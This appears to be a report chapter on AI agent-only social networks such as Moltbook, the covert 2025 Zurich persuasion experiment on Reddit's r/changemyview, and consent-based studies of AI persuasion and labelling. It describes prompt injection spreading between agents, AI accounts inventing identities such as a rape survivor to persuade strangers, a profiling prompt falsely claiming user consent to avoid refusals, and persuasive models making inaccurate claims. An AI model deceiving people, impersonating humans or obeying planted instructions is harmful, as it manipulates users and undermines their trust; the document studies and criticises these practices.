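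*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) studied interactions among groups of agents instead of pairs. It measured inequality of contacts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has equally many and close to 1 if a few have nearly all. Moltbook scored 0.78, compared with 0.37 for face-to-face contact among 403 people at an event. The comparison exaggerates the contrast, because nobody can talk to thousands of people at an event. The paper attributes the pattern to the platform's design, not the agents' limits.

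These results conflict less than they seem to. A site can have a human-looking distribution of popularity even if nobody holds a conversation, because a feed that favours popular posts will concentrate attention on them regardless of who is reading. De Marzo and colleagues mostly measured how much attention posts received, while the other studies measured whether the attention was mutual.

Sampling matters too. The three datasets with published sizes are very different:

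| Study | Posts | Comments | Agents | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, first two weeks | 226,938 | 447,043 | 55,932 | 2.0 |
| *Topological collapse*, January to March | 2.36 million | 3.16 million | 174,458 | 1.3 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | over 4 million | 19 million | about 185,000 | about 5 |

Li's dataset contains only 11.6% of the 3.86 million comments that agents had posted by 10 February. *Topological collapse* describes its own dataset as complete, but that dataset has only 3.16 million comments even though it runs to March. At least one of these totals must be missing comments, or the two must be based on different definitions of a comment.

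Missing comments make agents look less sociable than they are. Suppose two agents have each commented once on the other's posts, and a researcher collects a random tenth of all comments. The sample will contain both comments 1% of the time and exactly one of them 18% of the time, so most of the mutual exchanges that appear in it will look one-sided. Li accepts that selective collection may have biased the network results. This could explain part of the gap with human networks, but agents on Moltbook probably did reply to one another less than people do, because the comparison with Reddit also shows a gap in that direction.

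Abuse also makes behaviour on these networks harder to interpret. An analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory, which Li cites, found that positive sentiment fell by 43% in the first three days. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a June study from the security firm 10a Labs, identified 74 classes of malicious activity and described two dedicated spam campaigns. The number of classes doesn't show how common the activity was, but spam can distort every average in the table. Four accounts in Li's data posted 131,399 comments, about a third of the total in the first ten days. They posted nearly all of them on 5 February, so a study that ended the day before would have missed them.

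### Imitation or a new kind of group behaviour

Agents on Moltbook may be imitating human forums and science fiction about robots, both of which are common in the text that models learn from. Alexander's experience fits this reading. When he asked his own agent to take part, its comments resembled all the others, so such comments don't require a hidden human author or a long history with other agents. Instructions explain some of the remaining behaviour. In Li's data, posts that matched the topics in Moltbook's instruction file got almost five times as many upvotes as other posts.

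The technologist Azeem Azhar argues for the other reading. According to DW, he wrote that the interaction of thousands of agents "exceeds any individual agent's programming" and that communities, moderation norms and lasting identities had formed without a script. De Marzo and colleagues found patterns that are properties of the whole group, which gives his view some support.

The details are less favourable to Azhar. Li found that agents' posts varied so much that hardly any agents had a consistent subject or style, which would be odd if their identities persisted. Communities that discuss much the same things are weak evidence of community. The claim that "none of this was scripted" is also hard to reconcile with the checklist that agents downloaded from Moltbook's server. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, published in November 2026, describes Moltbook as a valuable large testbed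 but concludes that public posts alone can't show how far agents make their own decisions, or whether they have stable goals that differ from one agent to another.

Imitation therefore explains most of what made Moltbook famous, and the group patterns could come from the feed and the instructions. Researchers could test this more directly by giving identical agents either a live feed, where others respond to them, or a recording of one. If the agents with the live feed developed habits that the others never did, interaction would be the likely cause.

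Simulated platforms allow this kind of control because the researcher writes every prompt and can rerun the whole network with one rule changed. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a platform where agents with human-style personas could post, repost and follow one another. Even without an algorithm that promoted engaging posts, the agents formed partisan clusters, a few accounts attracted most of the attention, and more extreme voices spread further. Six proposed remedies, including a chronological feed, helped only modestly, and some eased one problem while worsening another. No outsider could have staged these results, but they can't establish that agents have a social life of their own, because the agents were imitating people. It is also unclear how closely the personas matched the people they stood for.

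### What carries over to accounts among people

Agent-only networks are useful for studying how operators behave. The four accounts that flooded Moltbook wrote more varied comments than the average agent, so a search for repeated text would have missed them. But when two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, and they mostly chose new posts with few upvotes, where an early comment is easy to see. A moderator on a human platform could look for accounts that repeatedly comment on the same posts within seconds of each other.

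Agent-only networks cannot show whether agents persuade people or pass as human, because the readers are other agents and no agent has to hide that it is a machine. The low rate of replies may also not hold on platforms with human users. Agents on Moltbook mostly followed instructions to look at a feed and perhaps comment, but an operator who wants an agent to argue with strangers will instruct it to answer every reply. Most of the data also come from the first months of 2026, and operators can now use stronger models.

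Agents and people are not completely separate on these networks. iLands, the service whose agents flooded inboxes with offers of paid work, describes itself as a network shared by agents and humans. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026, up from the roughly 27,000 agents its founder mentioned in September. Of these, 5,210 (about 7%) had published, interacted or changed their profile on X at least once. That is far more accounts than in most of the covert networks that companies have described, although the number posting regularly could be much lower. Koebler describes the agents as doing useless tasks and then begging for money, and an agent under pressure to get money could do the same in replies on X.

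### Harmful instructions passed between agents

Agents can mistake a stranger's post for a command, so someone can write a post containing instructions for any agent that reads it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The Simula analysis found such instructions in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. If they were spread evenly, an agent reading forty posts would encounter at least one about 65% of the time. The 2.6% figure does not measure how many agents obeyed the instructions.

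An instruction spreads by itself only if agents that obey it also repeat it, and if each causes more than one other agent to do the same. Shallow threads make that harder. Li suggests that manipulation may even be "self-limiting", because the influence of a human's post halves in less than one step down a chain of replies. But that estimate largely reflects message length. Human-influenced posts averaged 119 words and second-level replies averaged 16, which is still enough for a harmful link or command. A popular post could also reach thousands of agents directly, without a chain of replies.

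The instruction file that agents regularly fetched from Moltbook's server was a more serious weak point. Anyone who could change that file could have given instructions to every agent at once, without relying on agents to repeat them. The open database posed a similar but smaller danger, since an intruder could have added commands to a popular post that agents were already reading.

On a platform full of people, an attacker can also plant instructions for an AI-run account in replies to its posts. The damage depends on what the agent has access to. An agent that can only post might repeat a scam to its followers, while one connected to its owner's email might send private messages to a stranger. A moderator who sees an account suddenly start posting scams or private messages should keep the replies it received just before the change, because one of them may contain the instruction.

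## Judging the 2025 Reddit persuasion experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich tested whether AI-run accounts could change people's minds on the Reddit forum r/changemyview. The accounts argued with members, and the researchers counted how often a member conceded a point. Their draft paper reported success rates several times the human average. The experiment caused a scandal because nobody on the forum had known about it or agreed to take part.

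### The forum and its deltas

The forum, CMV for short, has nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion and invites others to argue against it, and the rules require every direct reply to challenge at least part of that opinion. If a reply makes the poster reconsider or modify the view, the poster awards it a delta, written Δ. Because deltas are public, a researcher can count successful arguments without surveying anyone.

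A user can award a delta without switching sides. The draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), illustrates the system with a post arguing that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. The poster awards one delta and thanks the commenter for raising "factors that I previously ignored", which could mean anything from a new opinion to a minor qualification of the old one.

### How the experiment worked

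The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, describe a six-step process:

1. A language model with web search removed new posts that needed knowledge of events after December 2023.
2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions, balancing them by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
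4. Models wrote 16 candidate replies.
5. Another model compared the candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left.
6. A "semi-automated" account posted the winner after a random delay, usually of about 15 minutes.

In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also saw the guessed traits. Both conditions used a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The third condition, community aligned, used a version of GPT-4o with extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

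The profiling prompt appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The prompt told the model to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and memories of college, and to choose from fixed options, including "unknown", for everything except location. It also falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The researchers probably included this statement to keep the model from refusing.

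The forum's moderators also object to the profiling on procedural grounds. In *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), the statement that told members about the experiment, they report that the university's ethics commission had authorised arguments based on values. The researchers later switched to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting the commission again.

### Invented identities and the claimed review

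The accounts used invented identities. The moderators list a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds a surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the comments. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. In 42.9% of these comments, the account claimed a social, professional or personal identity in the first person. The accounts appealed to direct personal experience in 64.7% and to formal credentials in only 3.9%.

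The invented identities probably also appeared outside the personalised condition, which is where The Decoder suggests they belonged. If the three conditions were about the same size, a third of the comments were personalised. Even if all of those claimed an identity, about another tenth of all comments must have done so in the other two conditions. Nobody outside the team can check this directly, because the archive does not record which condition produced each comment.

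According to the draft, a researcher reviewed every comment before it was posted to make sure it was not harmful or unethical. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, counts this in the study's favour. Such a review would put the accounts at level 2 of the five-level scale, where a human approves each message. Together the accounts posted about 15 comments a day, with a median length of 226 words, so one person could have read a day's comments in about a quarter of an hour. However, the draft's diagram of the six steps includes no review, and the researchers have not released a log of the comments they rejected.

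The reviewers let through an invented first-person story of statutory rape. The Decoder also reports that one account argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the researchers nevertheless told the forum that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". Either they read carelessly or their standard for harm was very loose. Human review offers little protection if the reviewer wants the message to go out. It also makes the researchers more responsible for the comments, since they could not claim that the agent had acted unsupervised.

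### The accounts Reddit caught

The researchers started with 34 accounts. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that Reddit shadowbanned 21 of them within two weeks. A shadowbanned account still seems to work for its owner, but other members cannot see its posts. The other 13 ran until the experiment ended.

Reddit's statements are consistent with these figures. Deccan Herald reported that its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the company had detected "many" of the accounts. In Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, a spokesperson said it had identified most of them before the researchers disclosed the experiment. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* asks why, if Reddit could detect the accounts, it waited for the moderators to complain before banning them. Reddit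 had not waited to act on the 21 shadowbanned accounts, since a shadowban already hides an account's posts. It is harder to explain why 13 accounts with the same operator, software and habit of replying within minutes lasted another three and a half months.

Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), which is weak evidence that it can recognise AI text. It does not seem to have explained how it detected them, and it may have relied on ordinary signs of spam, such as a batch of new accounts with something technical in common. Losing these accounts also did little to stop the operator, who completed a four-month campaign with the rest.

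The draft reports that members never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments, and treats this as a hint that botnets could blend in. This public silence is weak evidence that everyone was fooled, because the forum's rules discourage people from raising such concerns in public. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to explain that Rule 3 would not, on this occasion, prevent members from discussing fake AI accounts. A member who suspected one in January would have had good reason to keep quiet or report it privately. Any private reports evidently didn't expose the experiment, since the moderators didn't know about it at the time.

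### What the headline rates compare

The draft gives these results. The last column divides each rate by the human baseline.

| Condition | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
| Community aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

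The draft's phrase "between three and six times higher" seems to come from rounding the baseline to 3%. The figure compares the chance that an AI comment earned a delta with the chance that a direct reply from a human did. It does not mean that the AI accounts changed more minds in total than people did, because members wrote nearly all of the roughly 7,000 posts a day on the forum and so must have earned nearly all of the deltas.

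The Decoder reports totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, a rate of 7.7%. That is lower than the rate for any of the three conditions, so the two sets of figures cannot cover the same comments. The researchers had replied to 1,061 posts when they wrote the draft, but they discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478 (45%). If the conditions were equally large, their average rate was 14.6%, or about 70 deltas. The other 67 deltas would then belong to the 1,305 comments outside the analysis, a rate of about 5%.

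Some of those 1,305 comments were replies to deleted posts. Others may have come from shadowbanned accounts, whose comments posters could not see and so could not reward. The experiment was also still running when the researchers wrote the draft, so later comments would be in the total but not in the analysis. The moderators put the total at about 1,700, but Jaidka and Ahmed's archive has 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, which is still well over the draft's 1,061 posts.

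Discarding deleted posts probably raised the AI rates, because bored or annoyed posters may delete their threads, and they were unlikely to award a delta anyway. The draft does not specify whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If all 583 discarded posts are counted as failures, which is a pessimistic assumption, the AI accounts earned about 70 deltas from 1,061 posts, or 6.6%. That is still 2.4 times the human baseline, so the deletions could account for much of the reported gap, but probably not all of it.

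### Whether the AI was better than people

The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions but not to AI or human commenters, and the two groups of comments differed in more than authorship. The human baseline included every direct reply, regardless of length or effort. Each AI comment was selected from 16 candidates and usually arrived early, when the poster was most likely to be reading. The researchers report in the draft that adjusting for the time of the reply did not change the result. They also counted a human reply as a success if a delta appeared anywhere in the discussion beneath it, which favoured the humans.

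A comparison with individual members deals with some of these problems. The researchers calculated the success rate of everyone who had commented at least 30 times in the year before the experiment. The personalised condition had a higher success rate than 99.4% of these members and 98.2% of the "experts", people who had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The community-aligned condition beat 88.9% of members and 75.4% of experts. It is therefore hard to explain the whole result by the low effort put into the average reply.

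But the experts presumably had to argue as themselves. An honest member cannot invent a new identity, such as a rape survivor or a surrogate mother, to suit each thread. If invented experience won many of the deltas, the experiment measured the advantage of lying along with the advantage of AI, and a dishonest person might have done just as well. Jaidka and Ahmed found other differences that could matter. Of the AI comments, 74.8% referred to outside sources and 93.3% disagreed with something, both far higher than the rates earlier studies had found in human replies on the forum. A fourth condition, in which the models could not claim any personal experience, would have helped considerably to separate these explanations.

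Deltas are also an uncertain measure of belief. People come to CMV expecting a challenge, and some may award a delta out of courtesy or because they enjoyed the argument. The researchers did not ask anyone a week later what they thought. They also couldn't be sure that every poster was human or, as The Atlantic points out, that other commenters weren't using AI.

The comparison between the generic and personalised conditions is much sounder, because the researchers assigned posts to them at random and used the same models for both. With about 160 comments in each condition, the difference between 16.8% and 18.0% is about two deltas. Allowing for chance, personalising could have lowered the success rate by as much as 7 percentage points or raised it by as much as 10. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that profiling people, its most intrusive part, made the arguments more persuasive,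 though a moderate benefit is possible.

The community-aligned accounts did worse than the others, and chance doesn't easily explain the gap. But they used only a specially trained GPT-4o, while the others used a mixture of three models. The moderators complained that using several models confused the results, and for this condition they are right. It is impossible to tell whether imitating the forum's style hurt or whether GPT-4o was the wrong model to train.

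The experiment still shows that AI-run accounts can regularly earn deltas from strangers in an open forum, and that a few of them can do so for months without members publicly exposing them. They probably also did better than the average commenter, by an unknown margin. The draft's claim that they surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness" goes well beyond the evidence, and nobody can now improve that evidence because the researchers withdrew the draft and permanently stopped using the data. An integrity team would be wise to assume that an undisclosed account can argue as well as a practised member, but it should not use the sixfold figure to predict how many votes such accounts might change.

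### The argument over consent

The researchers defended themselves in their notice to the moderators and in later comments on the forum. Put together, their case goes like this:

1. The public needs to know whether AI can covertly persuade people, because hostile operators could use it that way.
2. Laboratory studies cannot settle this, because their participants are often paid and know that they are in a study.
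3. Asking for consent would have put people on their guard and spoiled the test.
4. The risk was minimal, since the posters had asked for counter-arguments, a researcher reviewed each comment, and the comments were a tiny share of the forum's traffic.
5. An ethics committee had reviewed the project, and the researchers would disclose it afterwards.
6. They were therefore justified in breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI.

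Hardly anyone disputes that the question is important. Logan MacGregor, a CMV moderator who told Ho that the experiment left him feeling violated, still thought the researchers were "right about the existential challenges of AI". People disagree about how much this study could add. The moderators argued that it showed nothing new, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that its general finding agrees with laboratory experiments. That agreement has some value, because effects found in the laboratory are often smaller in ordinary life. But an important question justifies a study only if the study can answer it. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs a Swiss cantonal research ethics commission, called the experiment's scientific quality "more than dubious" in Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* and added that "Bad science is bad ethics." His criticism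 has some force, because the study had no condition without invented personal experience.

The researchers have a stronger case for secrecy. A poster who knows that a reply came from a machine will read it differently, so a realistic test has to hide which replies those are. However, this doesn't explain why they hid the experiment from the moderators, who could have kept the secret. The moderators have since written that they would have refused, and The Decoder reports that the researchers apparently expected this. A likely refusal is a reason to find another forum or change the design. If it also excused researchers from asking, permission would matter only when people were sure to give it. CMV was also open to research. In *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, a moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum had taken part in earlier studies and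 was happy to help researchers who asked first.

The researchers could also have kept the use of AI secret without inventing stories of rape, and with some form of consent. A forum could announce that some replies may come from AI over the next three months and let members opt out. Members would become more suspicious, but of human and AI replies equally, so comparing the two would still be fair. Other researchers have found ways to limit who is deceived. *Outer Limits* (2026) describes software that shows participants invented posts inside Reddit's real interface and stops their votes and comments from reaching the community. Participants still wrongly believe that their votes count, which the paper acknowledges is deception, but bystanders are not deceived. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot slipped arguments into its ordinary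 conversations with participants, which shows that a test can hide the persuasion without the AI posing as human.

The university's commission agreed with the researchers that the risk of trauma and similar harms was minimal. The comments made up only about 0.2% of the forum's daily posts, but there were at least a thousand of them, and each went to a particular person who had asked for a conversation. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent could be low risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University was more worried about the forum, and asked whether its members would still trust that they weren't arguing with bots. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) also identifies risks to the marginalised groups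 whose members the accounts impersonated, and to other scientists, who may lose access to platforms as a result.

There is no public evidence that the experiment seriously injured anyone, but such evidence was very unlikely to surface because the researchers did not check on the people they argued with. A survivor of abuse who had confided in the fake counsellor might have stopped reading the forum before the experiment was announced. The design included no way to find out whether the prediction of "minimal risk" was wrong.

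The ethical review supported the study less than the researchers claimed. Their draft describes the study as approved, but the university told 404 Media that its committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The recommendations were not binding, and the researchers ignored the one about rules. They did keep their promise to disclose the study, writing to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after collecting the data, and asking to debrief the forum. Members did not find out until 40 days later, on 26 April, mainly because the moderators were waiting for the university to answer their complaint.

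The case for hiding individual replies is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, accepts that high social value can sometimes justify deception in research, but also expects researchers to engage with the communities they study. The Zurich team could have engaged with the Reddit community without spoiling the test.

### What the university and Reddit did

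The ethics commission initially told the moderators that it had investigated carefully and given the principal investigator a formal warning. It could not stop publication and did not want to, because it thought suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. On 28 April, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced that Reddit was preparing formal legal demands. Within days, the researchers apologised and decided not to publish. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and said it had refined its detection tools.

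The university then distanced itself from the study. It told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, and that no Zurich researchers or students were therefore involved while it ran. This account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning, or with the Zurich approval number that the researchers quoted to the moderators. It also made it unclear who was accountable. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, because her office first had to establish whether to investigate the university or individuals.

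The university also promised an internal inquiry. More than a year and a half later, there appears to be no public record of its findings or of what became of Reddit's legal demands. The clearest institutional change is the committee's stated plan to review such studies more strictly and to coordinate with online communities beforehand. In a message to Giovanni Spitale, a Zurich scholar who opposes experimenting on Reddit users without their knowledge, one of the researchers said they were getting dozens of death threats.

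Covert field research has continued in milder forms. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes accounts that gave awards to Reddit users who had not consented. The accounts' profiles said they were there to give awards, and one presented itself as a bot. The researchers considered private debriefing messages unworkable because users were unlikely to remember the award, so they planned a public post instead. That reasoning is acceptable for an award, but it would not be for an argument about somebody's experience of rape. A review board could apply a rough test: the more likely a person is to remember the encounter, the stronger the case for telling them individually. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) argues that ethics review alone is no longer adequate for such studies, because they also involve platform rules, contracts, privacy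 law and new laws on AI. In the Zurich case, separate bodies were responsible for several of these areas, and none of them stopped the experiment before it began.

### Testing on archived threads instead

The moderators' main counterexample was OpenAI, which had recently used a downloaded copy of CMV discussions to test how persuasive its models were. The models never argued with the forum's members. In a test of this kind, a model writes a reply to an old post, and raters compare it with the replies that people wrote at the time.

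A study in which raters judge replies to archived posts can compare AI with people better than the Zurich experiment did. The researcher can match replies to the same post, hide who wrote them, show them in random order and ban invented personal experience. Posts can't disappear partway through the study, and replies gain no advantage from arriving first. But the raters may never have cared about the subject, so their judgments can't show whether the original poster would have changed their mind. This kind of study also can't test whether Reddit's filters would remove an account.

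Using archived posts raises a much smaller consent problem because it does not expose the people who wrote them to a fake persona. Those people still did not volunteer for a persuasion test. OpenAI had an agreement with Reddit to train models on its content, but that permission came from the company, not from them.

The archive test would have been a sensible place to start, though the moderators went too far in treating it as a full replacement for a live one. The Zurich team could have used old threads to test whether honest AI replies were as persuasive as ones with invented personal histories, and whether profiling users added anything. The team's own results suggest that profiling would have been hard to justify after such a test. A live test could then have left out both the invented histories and the profiling, which would have made the proposal to the moderators far less alarming.

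## Measuring persuasion with consenting participants

The Zurich team counted deltas because it could not ask strangers on Reddit what they believed before and after an argument. Researchers with consenting participants can ask this, and can also decide who talks to a model, what it may say and how long the conversation lasts. Their experiments measure changes of opinion much better, but only among people who agreed to take part.

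### How a persuasion experiment works

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, usually from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a conversation with a model that argues for one side or to a control conversation about a harmless topic. Everyone rates the statement again afterwards, and in the better studies the researchers ask once more weeks or months later.

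Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 after the persuasive conversation and from 40 to 41 after the control. The effect is 13 points, because one point of the rise would have happened anyway. Some studies report only the before-and-after change, which can be misleading. Orchinik and Rand (2026) caution in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* that the total change in their own data is not a clean measure of persuasion. Their model nearly always argued against the participant's first answer, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even when nobody has argued with them.

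The same effect can also look large or small depending on the unit. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one openly persuasive conversation about a universal basic income moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. That was about half a point on a five-point scale, or 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It also raised the share of people on the model's side by 21 percentage points, because many started near the middle and needed only a small shift to cross it.

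### AI against trained persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding comparison with humans. In the study, 6,923 people chatted by text with either a recent model, such as GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, or a human persuader, without being told which. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours on average and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the effects on political opinions, compared with a chat about something non-political.

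| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| AI | 13 to 14 |
| Elite debaters, after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament for ordinary people | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |

No human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. But when the researchers contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An operator who wanted to affect a vote would need to reach people shortly before it or talk to them repeatedly, and the experiment did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

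Models also persuade people more than campaign advertising does, at least when people spend more time with them. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people. In the first, conversations raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of a human advocate. The video lasted a minute at most, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words, so part of the difference may come from the longer exposure.

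In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) assigned people to talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and Lin and colleagues found that roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out, so the results do not depend on deception. An account that does not disclose that it is an AI might be more persuasive because its readers are not wary, or less persuasive because they have no reason to keep reading.

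Opinions matter to a campaign mostly if people act on them. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to an AI made people more likely to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The conversations increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed opinions mostly among those who did not. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, although the experiments compared only 15 and 8 versions, too few to rule out a moderate link. An account could therefore help a campaign by getting sympathisers to act, even if it changes nobody's mind.

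### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes conversational AI persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers varied the models' instructions, size and training. Each row of the table shows how many points one change added to the persuasive effect.

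| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, freely available models | 2.3 |
| Persuasion training, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing in the original training | 1.6 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

More evidence that factual content persuades people comes from the contest with debaters, in which the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited some of the models to the debaters' pace, about 50 words every minute and a half, the number of claims fell to about 12, the effect fell by 4.2 points, and those models only tied with the coached debaters. Software assigned the limit at random, so this is good causal evidence, but the limit changed the speed and length of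 the messages as well as the number of claims.

Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit from the same instruction to use facts. It helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect almost in half, from 20 percentage points to 11. They also question the evidence from the election experiments, which tested the importance of facts by forbidding the models to use them, because that restriction may simply make a model argue worse. The results could both hold if making many relevant claims usually helps but telling a model to use facts does not always produce a good conversation. A moderator should not assume that an account full of statistics is more persuasive than one that tells people what to do next. Calls to action had the strongest association with changes of opinion in Chen and colleagues' conversations, though people who were already changing their minds may have prompted them.

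The claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checking rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive settings produced less accurate claims. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% otherwise. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that an AI with the most persuasive combination of settings would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or six or seven, would be inaccurate. The average conversation had about one inaccurate claim. The inaccuracies are probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. In the later contest with debaters, the share of false claims had almost no relationship with whether participants felt that their partner had lied, so user reports are unlikely to reveal an account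 that argues this way.

The persuasion training that worked used a second model, which had learned from earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the first model wrote at least 12 replies and the second chose one. The Zurich accounts selected their comments in a similar way. The training raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Bigger models were more persuasive, other things being equal, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. Restricting access to the largest models would therefore not keep persuasive AI away from an operator with a modest computer and some technical skill.

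**Personalisation.** Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average and no more than one point with any method. Personalisation seemed to matter more in an earlier experiment, reported in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), in which people debated either GPT-4 or another person. Without personalisation, GPT-4's advantage over humans was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31, meaning that a gap at least that large would appear 31% of the time if there were no real difference). But that result does not prove that GPT-4 was more persuasive with personalisation than without it. The study that found the gain of less than half a point was much larger and is better evidence. The Zurich experiment did not detect a benefit, which is compatible with one this small.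 Personal data might still help an operator choose whom to approach, which these experiments did not test.

### What labels do

Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely changes how much it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to one of three versions of the same chatbot. Opinions shifted by 12.6 points after a chat with no label and by 13.1 points with a prominent "AI-generated" label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including its goal and the order to hide that goal, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

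The plain label may have failed because it gave participants no new information, since at least 98% in every group recognised that they were talking to an AI. Many readers on a social platform would not know, and an older experiment with a written message is more informative about that situation. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought that an AI had written it, compared with nearly everyone who saw the label. Yet the label made no significant difference to the persuasive effect, which averaged 9.7 points. It could still have raised or lowered the effect by almost two points without the experiment detecting it.

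Earlier results look less consistent. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-generated. But a reader can call an argument weak and still move towards its conclusion, so studies that compare opinions before and after reading measure influence better.

Warning people that an AI may try to persuade them works better than labelling its messages as AI-written. Before a political conversation with a model, Orchinik and Rand told some of their 3,208 participants that models can be "prompted" to persuade and may present information selectively. This warning reduced opinion change by about 48%, and adding which side the model would take made no detectable difference. Warnings may do less when the AI agrees with the user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but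 not its influence* (2026) reports that explicit warnings about a flattering chatbot lowered people's trust in it without reducing its influence.

Even if an AI label does not change how persuasive an argument is, readers may use it to decide whether to engage with the account. The chat experiments could not measure that choice well because they required participants to hold a conversation. With a label, readers also know they are dealing with an AI, which has some value even if it does not change their opinions.

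### Persuading people out of false beliefs

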